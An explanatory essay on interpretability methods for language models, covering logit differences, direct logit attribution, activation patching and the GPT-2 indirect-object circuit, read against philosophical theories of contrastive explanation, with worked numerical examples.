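# Logit differences as contrastive explanations of language model outputs

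## How a language model scores its next token

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (piece of text). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of the network produce those probabilities, and much of their work uses a measurement called the logit difference. They pick the token whose selection they want to explain (the target, usually the correct answer) and another token the model might have produced instead (the foil), then subtract the foil's logit, or raw score, from the target's. Parts of the network that increase this difference count as part of the explanation of the answer.

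To see what the measurement picks up, one needs to know where the scores come from.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are common words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A token usually includes the space before a word, so " Mary" is a single token. Less common names are split into several tokens, so experiments on names tend to use names that are one token long.

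For each token $t$ in the vocabulary the network produces one number, the logit $\ell_t$. The softmax function turns the whole list of logits into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

A worked case comes from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for a widely used interpretability library. The model is GPT-2 small, the smallest of the family. The prompt is a sentence in which John and Mary have gone to the store, and it breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". These are the six highest-scoring next tokens:

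| Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 18.09 | 70.07% |
| the | 15.38 | 4.67% |
| John | 15.35 | 4.54% |
| them | 15.25 | 4.11% |
| his | 14.84 | 2.73% |
| her | 14.06 | 1.24% |

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74, so "Mary" is about $e^{2.74} \approx 15.5$ times as probable as "John". For any two tokens, the logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, because they share the denominator of the softmax.

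A single logit means little, because adding 1 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary leaves every probability unchanged. Logits have an arbitrary baseline, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) put it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

### The sum behind the logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute their logits from a sum of vectors. At each position in the text, the network keeps a vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned code for the token and its position. It then passes through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head brings in information from earlier positions, while an MLP works on one position at a time. Both take the current vector as input and add their output to it.

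Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They also point out that the heads in a layer operate independently and that their outputs simply add, although programmers usually write the computation in a form that hides this. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Leaving aside some constant terms, its residual stream at the end is

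$$x = e + \sum_{l}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + m_l\Big)$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ the output of that layer's MLP. That makes 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Each head or MLP is a component. The terms add up at the end, but they are not independent of each other, since what a head in layer 9 adds depends on what the components before it have already added.

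Two steps lead from $x$ to the logits. The first is the final layer normalisation,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the entries of $x$, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean.) The second step multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The logit of $t$ is the dot product $u_t \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x)$, so a token scores higher the more the normalised sum points along $u_t$.

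Only the division by $\sigma$ stands in the way of splitting a logit exactly into one share per component, because $\sigma$ depends on all the components at once. Direct logit attribution gets around this by taking the value of $\sigma$ from the actual run and treating it as a constant. Each component's output $c$, with mean entry $\bar c$, then gets the same scaling as the whole sum, and its contribution to token $t$ is the dot product of the scaled output with the token's unembedding vector:

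$$u_t\cdot\hat c, \qquad \hat c = \gamma\odot\frac{c-\bar c}{\sigma}$$

A component's contribution to a logit difference is $(u_{\text{target}}-u_{\text{foil}})\cdot\hat c$. In GPT-2 small, most of these contributions are close to zero. The TransformerLens notebook applies the method to eight prompts like the Mary-and-John one, and a handful of the 144 heads account for most of what the heads add to or subtract from the difference.

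Direct logit attribution keeps $\sigma$ fixed, but removing a component changes $\sigma$, which rescales the contributions of all the others. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting error by comparing direct logit attribution with an exact calculation that subtracts a head's output from the final sum and then normalises again. For the logit of the correct next token in ordinary text, the two differed in GPT-2 small by 49% of the average size of the exact effect. In a copy of the model fine-tuned to run without layer normalisation, the discrepancy was zero.

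Whether this is an error depends on what one wants to know. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) deliberately fix $\sigma$ because this matches the unembedding the model actually carried out. They call the result the component's direct effect, meaning what it adds to the logits without passing through later components. This is a share of a sum that the network computed. Baroni and colleagues reserve "direct effect" for the result of the removal, which is a prediction about a sum that the network did not compute. The 49% also concerns single logits, so it does not directly apply to differences between two logits.

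Researchers still use the approximation. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) applies it with the denominator fixed, and in one worked example the contributions add up to within 0.04 of an exact margin of 4.31 logits. This supports the total, but it is little evidence of how closely any single contribution would match the effect of removing that component. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) goes further and omits the effect of the normalisation from its score for each head.

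### Activation patching

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step of the computation. A head early in the network can determine the answer by changing what a later head does, even if the dot product of its own output with $u_t$ is close to zero. Detecting such a head requires measuring its total effect by altering its output, recomputing everything after it, and checking how the logits change.

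Activation patching does this with two prompts that call for different answers. Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the clean prompt. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives the corrupted prompt, for which the right answer is "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs:

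1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores the activations (the internal vectors) of its components.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the activation of one component with its stored value from the clean run. The network computes everything downstream of that component afresh.

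The researcher then repeats the third run for every component of interest. If $\mathrm{LD}$ is the logit difference, always with "Mary" as target and "John" as foil, the usual score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the patch recovered nothing, and a score of 1 means that it restored the full clean difference. The score falls below 0 if the patch pushes the difference further toward the foil than in the corrupted run, and rises above 1 if it pushes the difference further toward the target than in the clean run.

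Converting the score back into logits is sometimes helpful. In the TransformerLens notebook, the average difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a difference of zero, where the two names have equal logits. A patch that scores 0.2 has moved the difference by a fair amount, 1.42 logits, but the model still ranks the wrong name well above the right one.

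The notebook first patches the entire residual stream, one position and one layer at a time. In the early layers, restoring the clean vector at the second name recovers almost all of the logit difference, while restoring it at the last word has no effect. This reverses around layers 7 and 8. By then, attention heads have moved the relevant information from the second name to the last word, where the model makes its prediction.

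One can also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and see which patches break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions test different things. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, so the second test misses both. If the job needs both heads, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, so the first test misses them.

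### The indirect object task

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the best-known study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild*. In it, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small handles a task they call indirect object identification (IOI). The first clause names two people, the second clause repeats one of them as the subject, who gives something away, and the model should name the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. The correct answer is always the name that occurs only once.

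They then traced the logit difference backwards through the network. Their main tool was path patching, a form of patching in which the altered output of a head reaches only chosen later components. The result was a circuit, a subset of components that does most of the work of the task, made up of 26 attention heads. Four kinds of head matter most here:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one, and signal that the name has already occurred.
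- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the attention that the name mover heads pay to "John".
- Name mover heads attend from the end of the prompt to the names before it, mostly to "Mary", and raise the logit of the name they attend to.
- Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, and so work against the right answer.

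The remaining heads carry the duplicate signal by a second route or act as backups. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that knocking out all three name mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backups took over the copying. So a head can have a large direct effect on the logit difference but a small total effect.

To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with an average over similar sentences, and left the MLPs unchanged. The mean logit difference stayed within 13% of the full model's.

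GPT-2 small is a very small model by present standards, but researchers still study the IOI task. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies it in LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 alongside three sizes of GPT-2. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture trained from other random seeds. In each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads to find the smallest set that carries the answer, and that set varied between models. Wang and colleagues' circuit is therefore best taken as a description of one trained network, since another network could do the task just as well with different heads.

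Before looking for attention heads, Wang and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 small does the task. Over 100,000 examples, the mean logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them. The mean probability of the right name was 49%.

The first two figures are those of a model that has almost mastered the task, but the third is harder to interpret. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, so if "Mary" has 49%, "John" has about 1.4%, and nearly half of the probability goes to other tokens. The table above shows some of them for one prompt. "Mary" is more probable than average there, but "the" still comes second, narrowly ahead of "John", with "them" and "his" not far behind.

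In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used a stricter test, counting a success only when the first word GPT-2 small produced was the right name. A model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still fail this test by producing some third word. GPT-2 small passed on 239 of 300 IOI prompts, or 79.7%. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Their sentences differ from the ones Wang and colleagues used, so the stricter test may not explain the whole gap between 79.7% and 99.3%.

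The logit difference would also be 3.56 if "Mary" had a probability of 4.9% and "John" 0.14%. What in the network determines the two names' combined probability, and does an explanation of why "Mary" scored higher than "John" have to include it?

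## What "why this token rather than that one" asks

An explanation of "Mary" may have to cover the two names' combined probability, depending on what one wants explained. Philosophers have studied this dependence since the 1970s under the name "contrastive explanation", and parts of their work apply to logits almost unchanged.

### Facts, foils and contrast classes

The same words can pose different why-questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?", an example in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), means "why Adam rather than someone else?" if the speaker stresses "Adam", and "why the apple rather than something else?" if the speaker stresses "apple". Bas van Fraassen made these alternatives part of the question in *The Scientific Image* (1980). In his theory, a why-question has a topic, the statement to be explained, and a contrast class, which contains the topic and the statements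 it competes with. Anyone who asks the question assumes that the topic is true and its competitors are false.

A good answer for one contrast class can be useless for another. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), Adam's hunger explains why he ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve. But if he was hungry enough to eat anything, his hunger does not explain why he ate the apple rather than a pear.

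Peter Lipton studied contrasts with a single alternative, the foil. His Difference Condition (1990) requires an explanation of "why P rather than Q" to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If Smith has paresis and Jones does not, Smith's untreated syphilis explains the difference unless Jones had it too. Only a minority of people with late-stage syphilis develop paresis, so the explanation works without making Smith's illness likely.

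Lipton argues that we can't explain why P happened rather than Q by explaining P and adding that P ruled out Q, because this makes the choice of foil, Q, irrelevant. Suppose Johnson wins a race held at high altitude. If Johnson and Williams both run well at altitude and Christie does not, the altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, but not why Johnson rather than Williams did.

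The foil matters in the same way for neural networks. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied a classifier that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral. Such classifiers tend to choose "entailment" when all the content words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about this overlap from the network's internal representation, then measured the change in entailment's share of the combined probability of "entailment" and one foil. This share fell by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral" and by 0.006 when it was "contradiction". Word overlap therefore explains much of why the classifier chose entailment rather than neutral, but almost none of why it chose entailment rather than contradiction.

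### The Difference Condition inside a network

Lipton admitted that his condition fits some contrasts badly. It works best with two actual cases, such as Smith and Jones, each with its own history. When the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls, there is only one thermometer, so there is no second history in which to look for a missing counterpart. A language model's higher logit for "Mary" than for "John" is like the thermometer case, because both logits come from one run on one prompt.

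Logits can avoid this problem because each name has its own score and the same components contribute to both. One can treat what a component adds to the "John" score as the counterpart of what it adds to the "Mary" score. A name mover head that copies "Mary" adds a lot to the "Mary" score and little to the "John" score, so it meets the Difference Condition. A head that adds 2 to both scores doesn't meet it, and subtracting one score from the other removes its contribution.

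The match fails when the counterpart comes from a different component. Suppose head A adds 3 to "Mary", head B adds 3 to "John", and head C adds 1 to "Mary". Their contributions to the logit difference are +3, −3 and +1, so a researcher who ranks heads by contribution will put A first. But C looks like the better answer under Lipton's condition, because B's contribution offsets A's.

Lipton used a case like this against David Lewis, who held that a cause of the fact explains the contrast if it would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis had gone to Monash University rather than to Oxford, and he said the invitation from Monash explained why. Lipton objected that the invitation would explain nothing if Oxford had also invited Lewis, although it would still meet Lewis's requirement. Scores for single heads are like Lewis's account because they treat each cause separately, so the researcher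 has to notice which heads offset each other. It is unclear how to do this in general, since Lipton left open what makes two causes "correspond" and what to do when some differences favor the fact and others favor the foil.

### From two logits to one conditional probability

Since the logit difference is the logarithm of $p_t/p_f$, the target's probability over the foil's, one can turn it into the probability of the target given that the output is one of the two:

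$$p(\text{target}\mid\text{target or foil})=\frac{p_t}{p_t+p_f}=\frac{1}{1+p_f/p_t}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathrm{LD}}}$$

The last expression is the logistic function of the logit difference. A difference of 0 gives 50%. The difference of 2.74 between "Mary" and "John" in the table of GPT-2's six top tokens gives 94%, and a difference of 3.56 gives 97%. The probabilities of "the", "them" and all other tokens do not affect the result. Softmax here satisfies the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available.

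Jacovi and colleagues' share is this same conditional probability. It rises and falls with the logit difference, but not in proportion. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 raises the share from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 3.56 to 4.56 raises the share only from 97% to 99%. A component that changes one measure therefore changes the other, but components can rank differently on the two measures when compared across prompts.

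Christopher Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, arrived at a conditional probability of this kind from a different problem. Some philosophers accept that one can explain why a chance event happened, yet deny that one can explain why it happened rather than something else. Hitchcock argued that this position is unstable: if chance events have explanations, so do contrasts between them. His definition, which Elliott Sober quotes in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, counts $X$ as relevant to "why $E$ rather than $A$?" when

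$$P(E\mid X, B, E\text{ or }A)\neq P(E\mid B, E\text{ or }A)$$

where $B$ stands for background assumptions. Let $E$ be the target's appearance as the next token, $A$ the foil's, and $X$ the actual state of some component. If $B$ fixes everything else that feeds into the output, the left-hand side is the logistic function of the logit difference.

The rest of the definition matches a patching experiment less closely. Its right-hand side averages over the states the component might have been in, while an experimenter compares the actual state with one chosen alternative. If the component has only two possible states, both tests give the same result on relevance. Hitchcock's formula also conditions on the state, whereas a patch sets it, so the formula needs background assumptions that rule out a mere correlation between the state and the output.

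Sober objects to considering only two outcomes. One can ask why Willy Sutton robbed banks rather than candy stores without assuming that he had no other options, and a factor can be relevant among two outcomes but irrelevant among three. Suppose a component changes the probabilities of "Mary", "John" and "the" from 40%, 20% and 40% to 40%, 10% and 50%. The share of "Mary" rises from 67% to 80% if only the two names are counted, but stays at 40% among all three tokens. In Sober's view, which outcomes to include depends on the process behind them and can't be settled by the question alone. GPT-2 assigns probabilities to about 50,000 tokens, so restricting the comparison to two is the researcher's decision.

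### The two contrasts in a patching experiment

Jonathan Schaffer argued in *Contrastive Causation* (2005) that causes, as well as outcomes, need alternatives. Weber and De Bal quote his formula, which gives causation four places: "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are sets of alternatives.

Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* gives the example of a railway switch with three settings. "Local" brings the train slowly to the station, "express" brings it there swiftly, and "broken" derails it. Someone sets the switch to local. Setting it to local rather than express caused the passengers to arrive slowly rather than swiftly, and setting it to local rather than broken caused them to arrive slowly rather than be derailed. But setting it to local rather than broken did not cause them to arrive slowly rather than swiftly, because setting it to broken would not have brought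 them there swiftly. As a rough test, Schaffer asks whether the alternative effect would have occurred if the alternative cause had.

Many philosophers hold instead that causation relates only a cause and an effect, and that contrasts merely affect which causal claims are worth making in a conversation. Researchers who patch activations needn't settle this dispute, because they have to choose both contrasts to compute a score for the logit difference either way.

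Patching experiments that measure logit difference compare two states of a component on the cause side, usually its activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and compare the target with the foil on the effect side. They give a score of zero to a component whose activation is the same on both prompts, however much it contributes to the answer, and to one that changes the target and foil logits equally, however much its activation differs. Direct logit attribution uses no second prompt, but it also makes an implicit comparison on the cause side, between what the component added and its having added nothing.

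Lipton thought that comparing Smith with Jones was only a substitute for comparing Smith as he is with Smith as he would have been without paresis, which nobody can observe. Activation patching comes closer to this ideal, because a researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with one activation changed. But a patch shows what would have followed from a different activation, not what would have been different earlier if "John" had had the higher logit.

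Causal claims can also form chains when both the cause and the effect are contrasted with alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) points out that the effect and its alternative at one link can serve as the cause and its alternative at the next. The IOI circuit is a chain of this kind. The clean rather than the corrupted output of the S-inhibition heads causes the name movers to attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and this causes the logits to favour "Mary" rather than "John". Zhang and Nanda measured the name movers' attention and found that on clean prompts the right name received 0.58 of it on average. On the corrupted prompts the pattern was the same with the names' roles exchanged.

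Although the two contrasts are separate choices, many experiments tie them together. In Zhang and Nanda's standard example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The target is "Paris" and the foil is "Rome", the corrupted prompt's own answer. Other pairings are possible, and Schaffer's test separates them, assuming a model that knows where both buildings are:

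| Cause-side contrast | Effect-side contrast | Would the alternative cause have led to the foil? |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower rather than Colosseum | Paris rather than Rome | Yes |
| Eiffel Tower rather than Colosseum | Paris rather than London | No |
| Eiffel Tower rather than random noise | Paris rather than Rome | No |

Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on 145 pairs of such prompts, and its average accuracy was 49.0%. For many pairs, then, the model probably lacked the assumed knowledge and would not have answered the corrupted prompt with the foil.

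With "Rome" as the foil, a patch can raise the logit difference either by raising the logit of "Paris" or by removing the support that the Colosseum gave to "Rome". With "London" as the foil, the support for "Rome" would no longer count, and the score would mostly reflect changes in the logit of "Paris". The formula would still return a number, probably a positive one, so a researcher would get no warning that the contrasts don't match.

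Zhang and Nanda also corrupted prompts by adding random (Gaussian) noise to the embeddings of the subject, here the Eiffel Tower. A prompt corrupted with noise has no answer of its own, so they reused "Rome" as the foil. This changed the contrast on the cause side but not the one on the effect side, and the results changed too. When they restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement of the subject. With five layers at a time, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely visible with replacement.

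Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the network's mechanisms by putting it into states that don't occur with ordinary text. A change in the question may also contribute. When the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower, the subject is still a landmark, but heavy noise can destroy the information that it is one. Restoring the clean activations then brings back that information as well as the difference between Paris and Rome.

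### From a changed difference to an explanation

With both contrasts in place, the argument for reading patching results as contrastive explanations has four premises:

1. On a given prompt, the model favours the target over the foil, and this is the fact to be explained.
2. The logit difference measures that fact. It is positive exactly when the target is more probable than the foil.
3. Switching a component from its actual state to an alternative one, and recomputing everything after it, shows how far the logit difference depends on the actual state rather than the alternative.
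4. If the target's probability, given that the output is the target or the foil, depends on something, then that thing helps to explain why the model favours the target over the foil.

It follows that a component whose state changes the logit difference helps explain the preference, relative to the alternative state the researcher chose. The second premise is arithmetic. The third describes what a patch does, although a backup component can make the measured dependence small. Most of the philosophical dispute is over the fourth premise, the step from dependence to explanation, which Hitchcock accepts but Sober does not.

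In Sober's counterexample, someone tosses a fair coin instead of one biased toward tails, and it lands heads. Choosing the fair coin raised the probability of heads, but the coin's fairness does not explain why it landed heads rather than tails. Similarly, a patch that scores 0.5 in the TransformerLens notebook raises the logit difference a good deal but leaves "Mary" and "John" equally probable.

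Under Sober's own rule, $X$ explains why $E$ rather than $A$ happened only if $X$ describes causes of $E$ that are also causes of $A$'s not happening, and $X$ makes $E$ more probable than $A$. The second condition holds when the logit difference is above zero, but the first can't be checked from the logit difference alone. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit for "Mary" and 1 to the logit for "John", which raises the difference by 1 on any prompt. If "Mary" starts at 49% and "John" at 1.4%, the probability of "John" falls to 0.9%, because the gain for "Mary" takes probability away from every other token. If they start at 4.9% and 0.14%, the probability of "John" rises to 0.29%, so by Sober's rule the component cannot explain why the model did not produce "John".

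The appropriate rule depends on how much one claims for a component. Hitchcock's rule is enough to support the claim that a head is one of the factors behind a preference, which is usually all a single patch can show. Sober's rule is the better test of whether a set of components accounts for the preference. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit meets at least Sober's requirement on probabilities, since its mean logit difference stayed close to the full model's and well above zero.

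### Preferences, events and third tokens

The first premise also needs defending. Both names have some probability, so if a program samples the next token at random, the network's output does not determine which name will appear. The logit difference may therefore explain only a graded preference, not why "Mary" was produced.

This is true of a patching experiment, which uses the logits and doesn't require sampling a token. Such an experiment explains why the difference is, say, 3.55 rather than −3.55. Jacovi and colleagues allow for this, noting that the fact to be explained can be a model's probability instead of its prediction. The network computes that number deterministically, so Hitchcock's problem about chance doesn't arise. But the contrast is now between two values of a quantity, and "rather than John" only specifies which quantity.

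The explanation of why the program output one token rather than another depends largely on how it picks tokens. If it always takes the highest-scoring one, the logits determine the output. If it samples, picking a token is like drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one green ball for every four red ones. The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that the urn's contents can explain why someone drew a green ball, but not why the ball was green rather than red. Sober agrees, and adds that they do explain why the ball was green rather than purple.

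Suppose, similarly, that a program samples from the distribution in the table of six tokens and draws "John" (4.54%). By Sober's requirement on probabilities, the logits could explain why it drew "John" rather than "them" (4.11%), but not why it drew "John" rather than "the" (4.67%) or "Mary" (70.07%). To explain those contrasts, one would have to cite the random number the program used.

The other difficulty is that a third token can have a higher logit than both names. Asking "Why Mary rather than John?" about the output presupposes that the model produced "Mary". If it produced "the", that presupposition is false, and we should reject the question rather than answer it. GPT-2 small produced a word other than the right name on nearly all of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts about "the keys". A researcher could still compute a logit difference for each of those prompts, and it could well be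 positive. The difference would be relevant to why the model ranked one name above the other, which is a sensible question, but not to why the model produced the word it did.

A researcher can avoid the false presupposition by keeping only the prompts on which the target has the highest logit. Even then, the logit difference doesn't measure how probable the names were. Sober tentatively suggests measuring the strength of a contrastive explanation by subtracting one probability from the other. With "Mary" at 49% and "John" at 1.4%, this gives 47.6 percentage points. With "Mary" at 4.9% and "John" at 0.14%, it gives 4.8 points, although the logit difference is 3.56 in both cases.

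A token can be more likely than each alternative but less likely than all of them combined. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%. When "Mary" has that probability, its logit is much higher than that of "John", but the next token is still slightly more likely to be something other than "Mary". Similarly, Sober accepts that syphilis explains why one man rather than another has paresis, but denies that it explains why a man has paresis rather than not, because most people with syphilis never develop it.

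## What cancels when two logits are subtracted

Two names can have the same logit difference whether their combined probability is high or low, so subtracting one logit from the other must remove whatever sets that combined probability. The network's last step, which turns the final vector into logits, determines exactly what the subtraction removes.

### One direction out of 768

In direct logit attribution, a component's contribution to the logit difference depends on its scaled output $\hat c$ and on a single vector $v$:

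$$v = u_{\text{target}}-u_{\text{foil}}, \qquad \text{contribution} = v\cdot\hat c$$

The contribution is zero exactly when $\hat c$ is orthogonal to $v$. The outputs that meet this condition form the measurement's blind set, which in GPT-2 small spans 767 of the 768 dimensions of a component's output. In 766 of these dimensions the output affects neither logit, and in the remaining one it changes both by the same amount.

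Components rarely score exactly zero, because a real output almost never lies entirely within the blind set. But if an output pointed in a random direction, on average only 1/768 of its squared length would lie along the direction that affects the logit difference. So a component can add a long vector to the residual stream and barely change the logit difference.

It helps to split what a component does to the pair into two parts. If it adds $a$ to the target's logit and $b$ to the foil's, then

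$$s=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad d=a-b,\qquad a=s+\frac d2,\qquad b=s-\frac d2$$

The mean $s$ is the shared contribution, and $d$ is the contribution to the logit difference. Attribution on the logit difference keeps $d$ and discards $s$. Both $s$ and $d$ cover only direct effects; a component can also change the difference through later components or the normalisation.

### A model with five components

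An example model has four tokens in its vocabulary and five components, whose outputs add up to the logits. The components don't affect one another, so removing one only subtracts its row of outputs from the logits. The target is "Mary" and the foil is "John".

| Component | Mary | John | Alice | the | Shared contribution | Contribution to difference | P(Mary) without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
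| A: promotes names | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.26 |
| B: moves the indirect object | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| C: suppresses the subject | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.76 |
| D: boosts names in the prompt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| E: prior for common words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | |

With all five components in place, "Mary" has a probability of 0.81. The logit difference is 3, of which B contributes 2 and C contributes 1. A researcher who looked only at the difference would report a mechanism with two parts, one that copies the right name and one that suppresses the wrong one.

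Removing A leaves logits of 3, 0, 0 and 4. The difference between "Mary" and "John" is still 3, and "Mary" still has 95% of the two names' combined probability. But the probability of "Mary" has fallen from 0.81 to 0.26, and "the" is now the most likely output, at 0.71.

Ranking the components by how much removing each one lowers the probability of "Mary" gives a different order. A comes first, then B, then D, which contributes nothing to the logit difference. C comes fourth, although it supplies a third of the difference. C suppresses "John", which has a probability of only 4% to begin with, so removing C lowers the probability of "Mary" slightly.

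Neither ranking is wrong. A supports "Mary" and "John" equally, so on Lipton's account it doesn't belong in an explanation of why the model preferred one to the other. But it would be a mistake to present B and C as the explanation of why the model produced "Mary", because "Mary" depends most on A. Whether trained networks contain components like A is an empirical question that the toy model can't settle.

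### A single logit has no fixed zero

Some of this cancellation is necessary, because adding a constant $k$ to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e^k$ and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Conversely, two lists of logits that give the same probabilities can differ only by a constant, as *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves. The probabilities therefore determine the difference between any two logits, but not the value of any single logit.

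The constant can be large. "Mary" had a logit of 18.09 in the TransformerLens example, but that library shifts logits by default so that their average over the vocabulary is zero. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) reports that without this shift, the logit of GPT-2's highest-scoring token is around −100. The paper tested AttnLRP, a method that divides a token's score among the words of the prompt so that the shares add up to the score. With the raw logit, the shares added up to a negative number on 99.5% of examples, as if the prompt as a whole had counted against the highest-scoring token, and the method scored 6% on the paper's faithfulness test, far below chance.

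Chen and colleagues fixed this by subtracting either the average logit of the whole vocabulary or the logit of a foil. The first option, called centring, amounts to subtracting the mean unembedding vector $\bar u$ from every token's vector. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses the same operation to keep logits small during training, and notes that this leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged. Centring also leaves the logit difference unchanged, because $(u_{\text{target}}-\bar u)-(u_{\text{foil}}-\bar u)$ is still $v$.

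Centring and subtracting a foil both remove the arbitrary constant, but subtracting a foil can also remove information that centring keeps. Centring turns A's row into (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, −2.25), which still shows A's support for names over "the". Subtracting the logit of "John" removes that as well. The arbitrary zero is a good reason not to rely on a single raw logit, but it doesn't justify ignoring A. The justification for that has to be that the question is only about the two names.

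A constant also doesn't cancel in models that apply soft-capping, which limits the range of each logit $z$ by replacing it with $s\tanh(z/s)$ before the softmax. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that a shift common to all logits before the cap is no longer common after it. With $s=30$, logits of 6 and 3 differ by 2.93 after capping. Adding 20 to both beforehand reduces the difference to 1.64. In such a model, a component that promotes two names equally can reduce the measured preference between them, unless the researcher takes the difference before the cap.

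### Telling the zeros apart

A, D and E all contribute zero to the difference, A and D because they raise both names' logits equally, and E because it affects neither. The simplest way to distinguish these cases is to look at the two logits separately. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend checking individual logits or log-probabilities because the same change in the difference can come from the target or from the foil.

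Log-probabilities are the safer choice, because contributions to raw logits depend on where one puts the zero. Subtracting 4 from every entry of E's row gives (−4, −4, −4, 0), which has exactly the same effect on the probabilities. So E can equally well be a component that suppresses names, and A one that suppresses "the". The logarithm of a token's probability doesn't have this ambiguity:

$$\log p(t)=\ell_t-\log\sum_v e^{\ell_v}$$

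Removing A lowers each name's log-probability by 1.13, and removing E raises each by 0.11. Both components therefore affect the two names, even though removing either one leaves the logit difference unchanged.

Only the last term in the formula involves "Alice" and "the", and it cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) notes this for cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct token. To see the effect of other tokens, a researcher has to examine the two log-probabilities separately.

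A component can also affect the difference on every prompt and still score zero on average. For example, suppose a component F adds 1 to the logit of whichever name comes first. With "Mary" as the right answer, it adds 1 to the difference if the sentence begins "When Mary and John" and subtracts 1 if it begins "When John and Mary". Over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, its mean contribution is zero. Averaging the contributions to each logit separately doesn't reveal the effect either, because F adds an average of 0.5 to both the target and the foil, just like a weaker version of D. Only the scores for individual prompts show that F never promotes both names at once.

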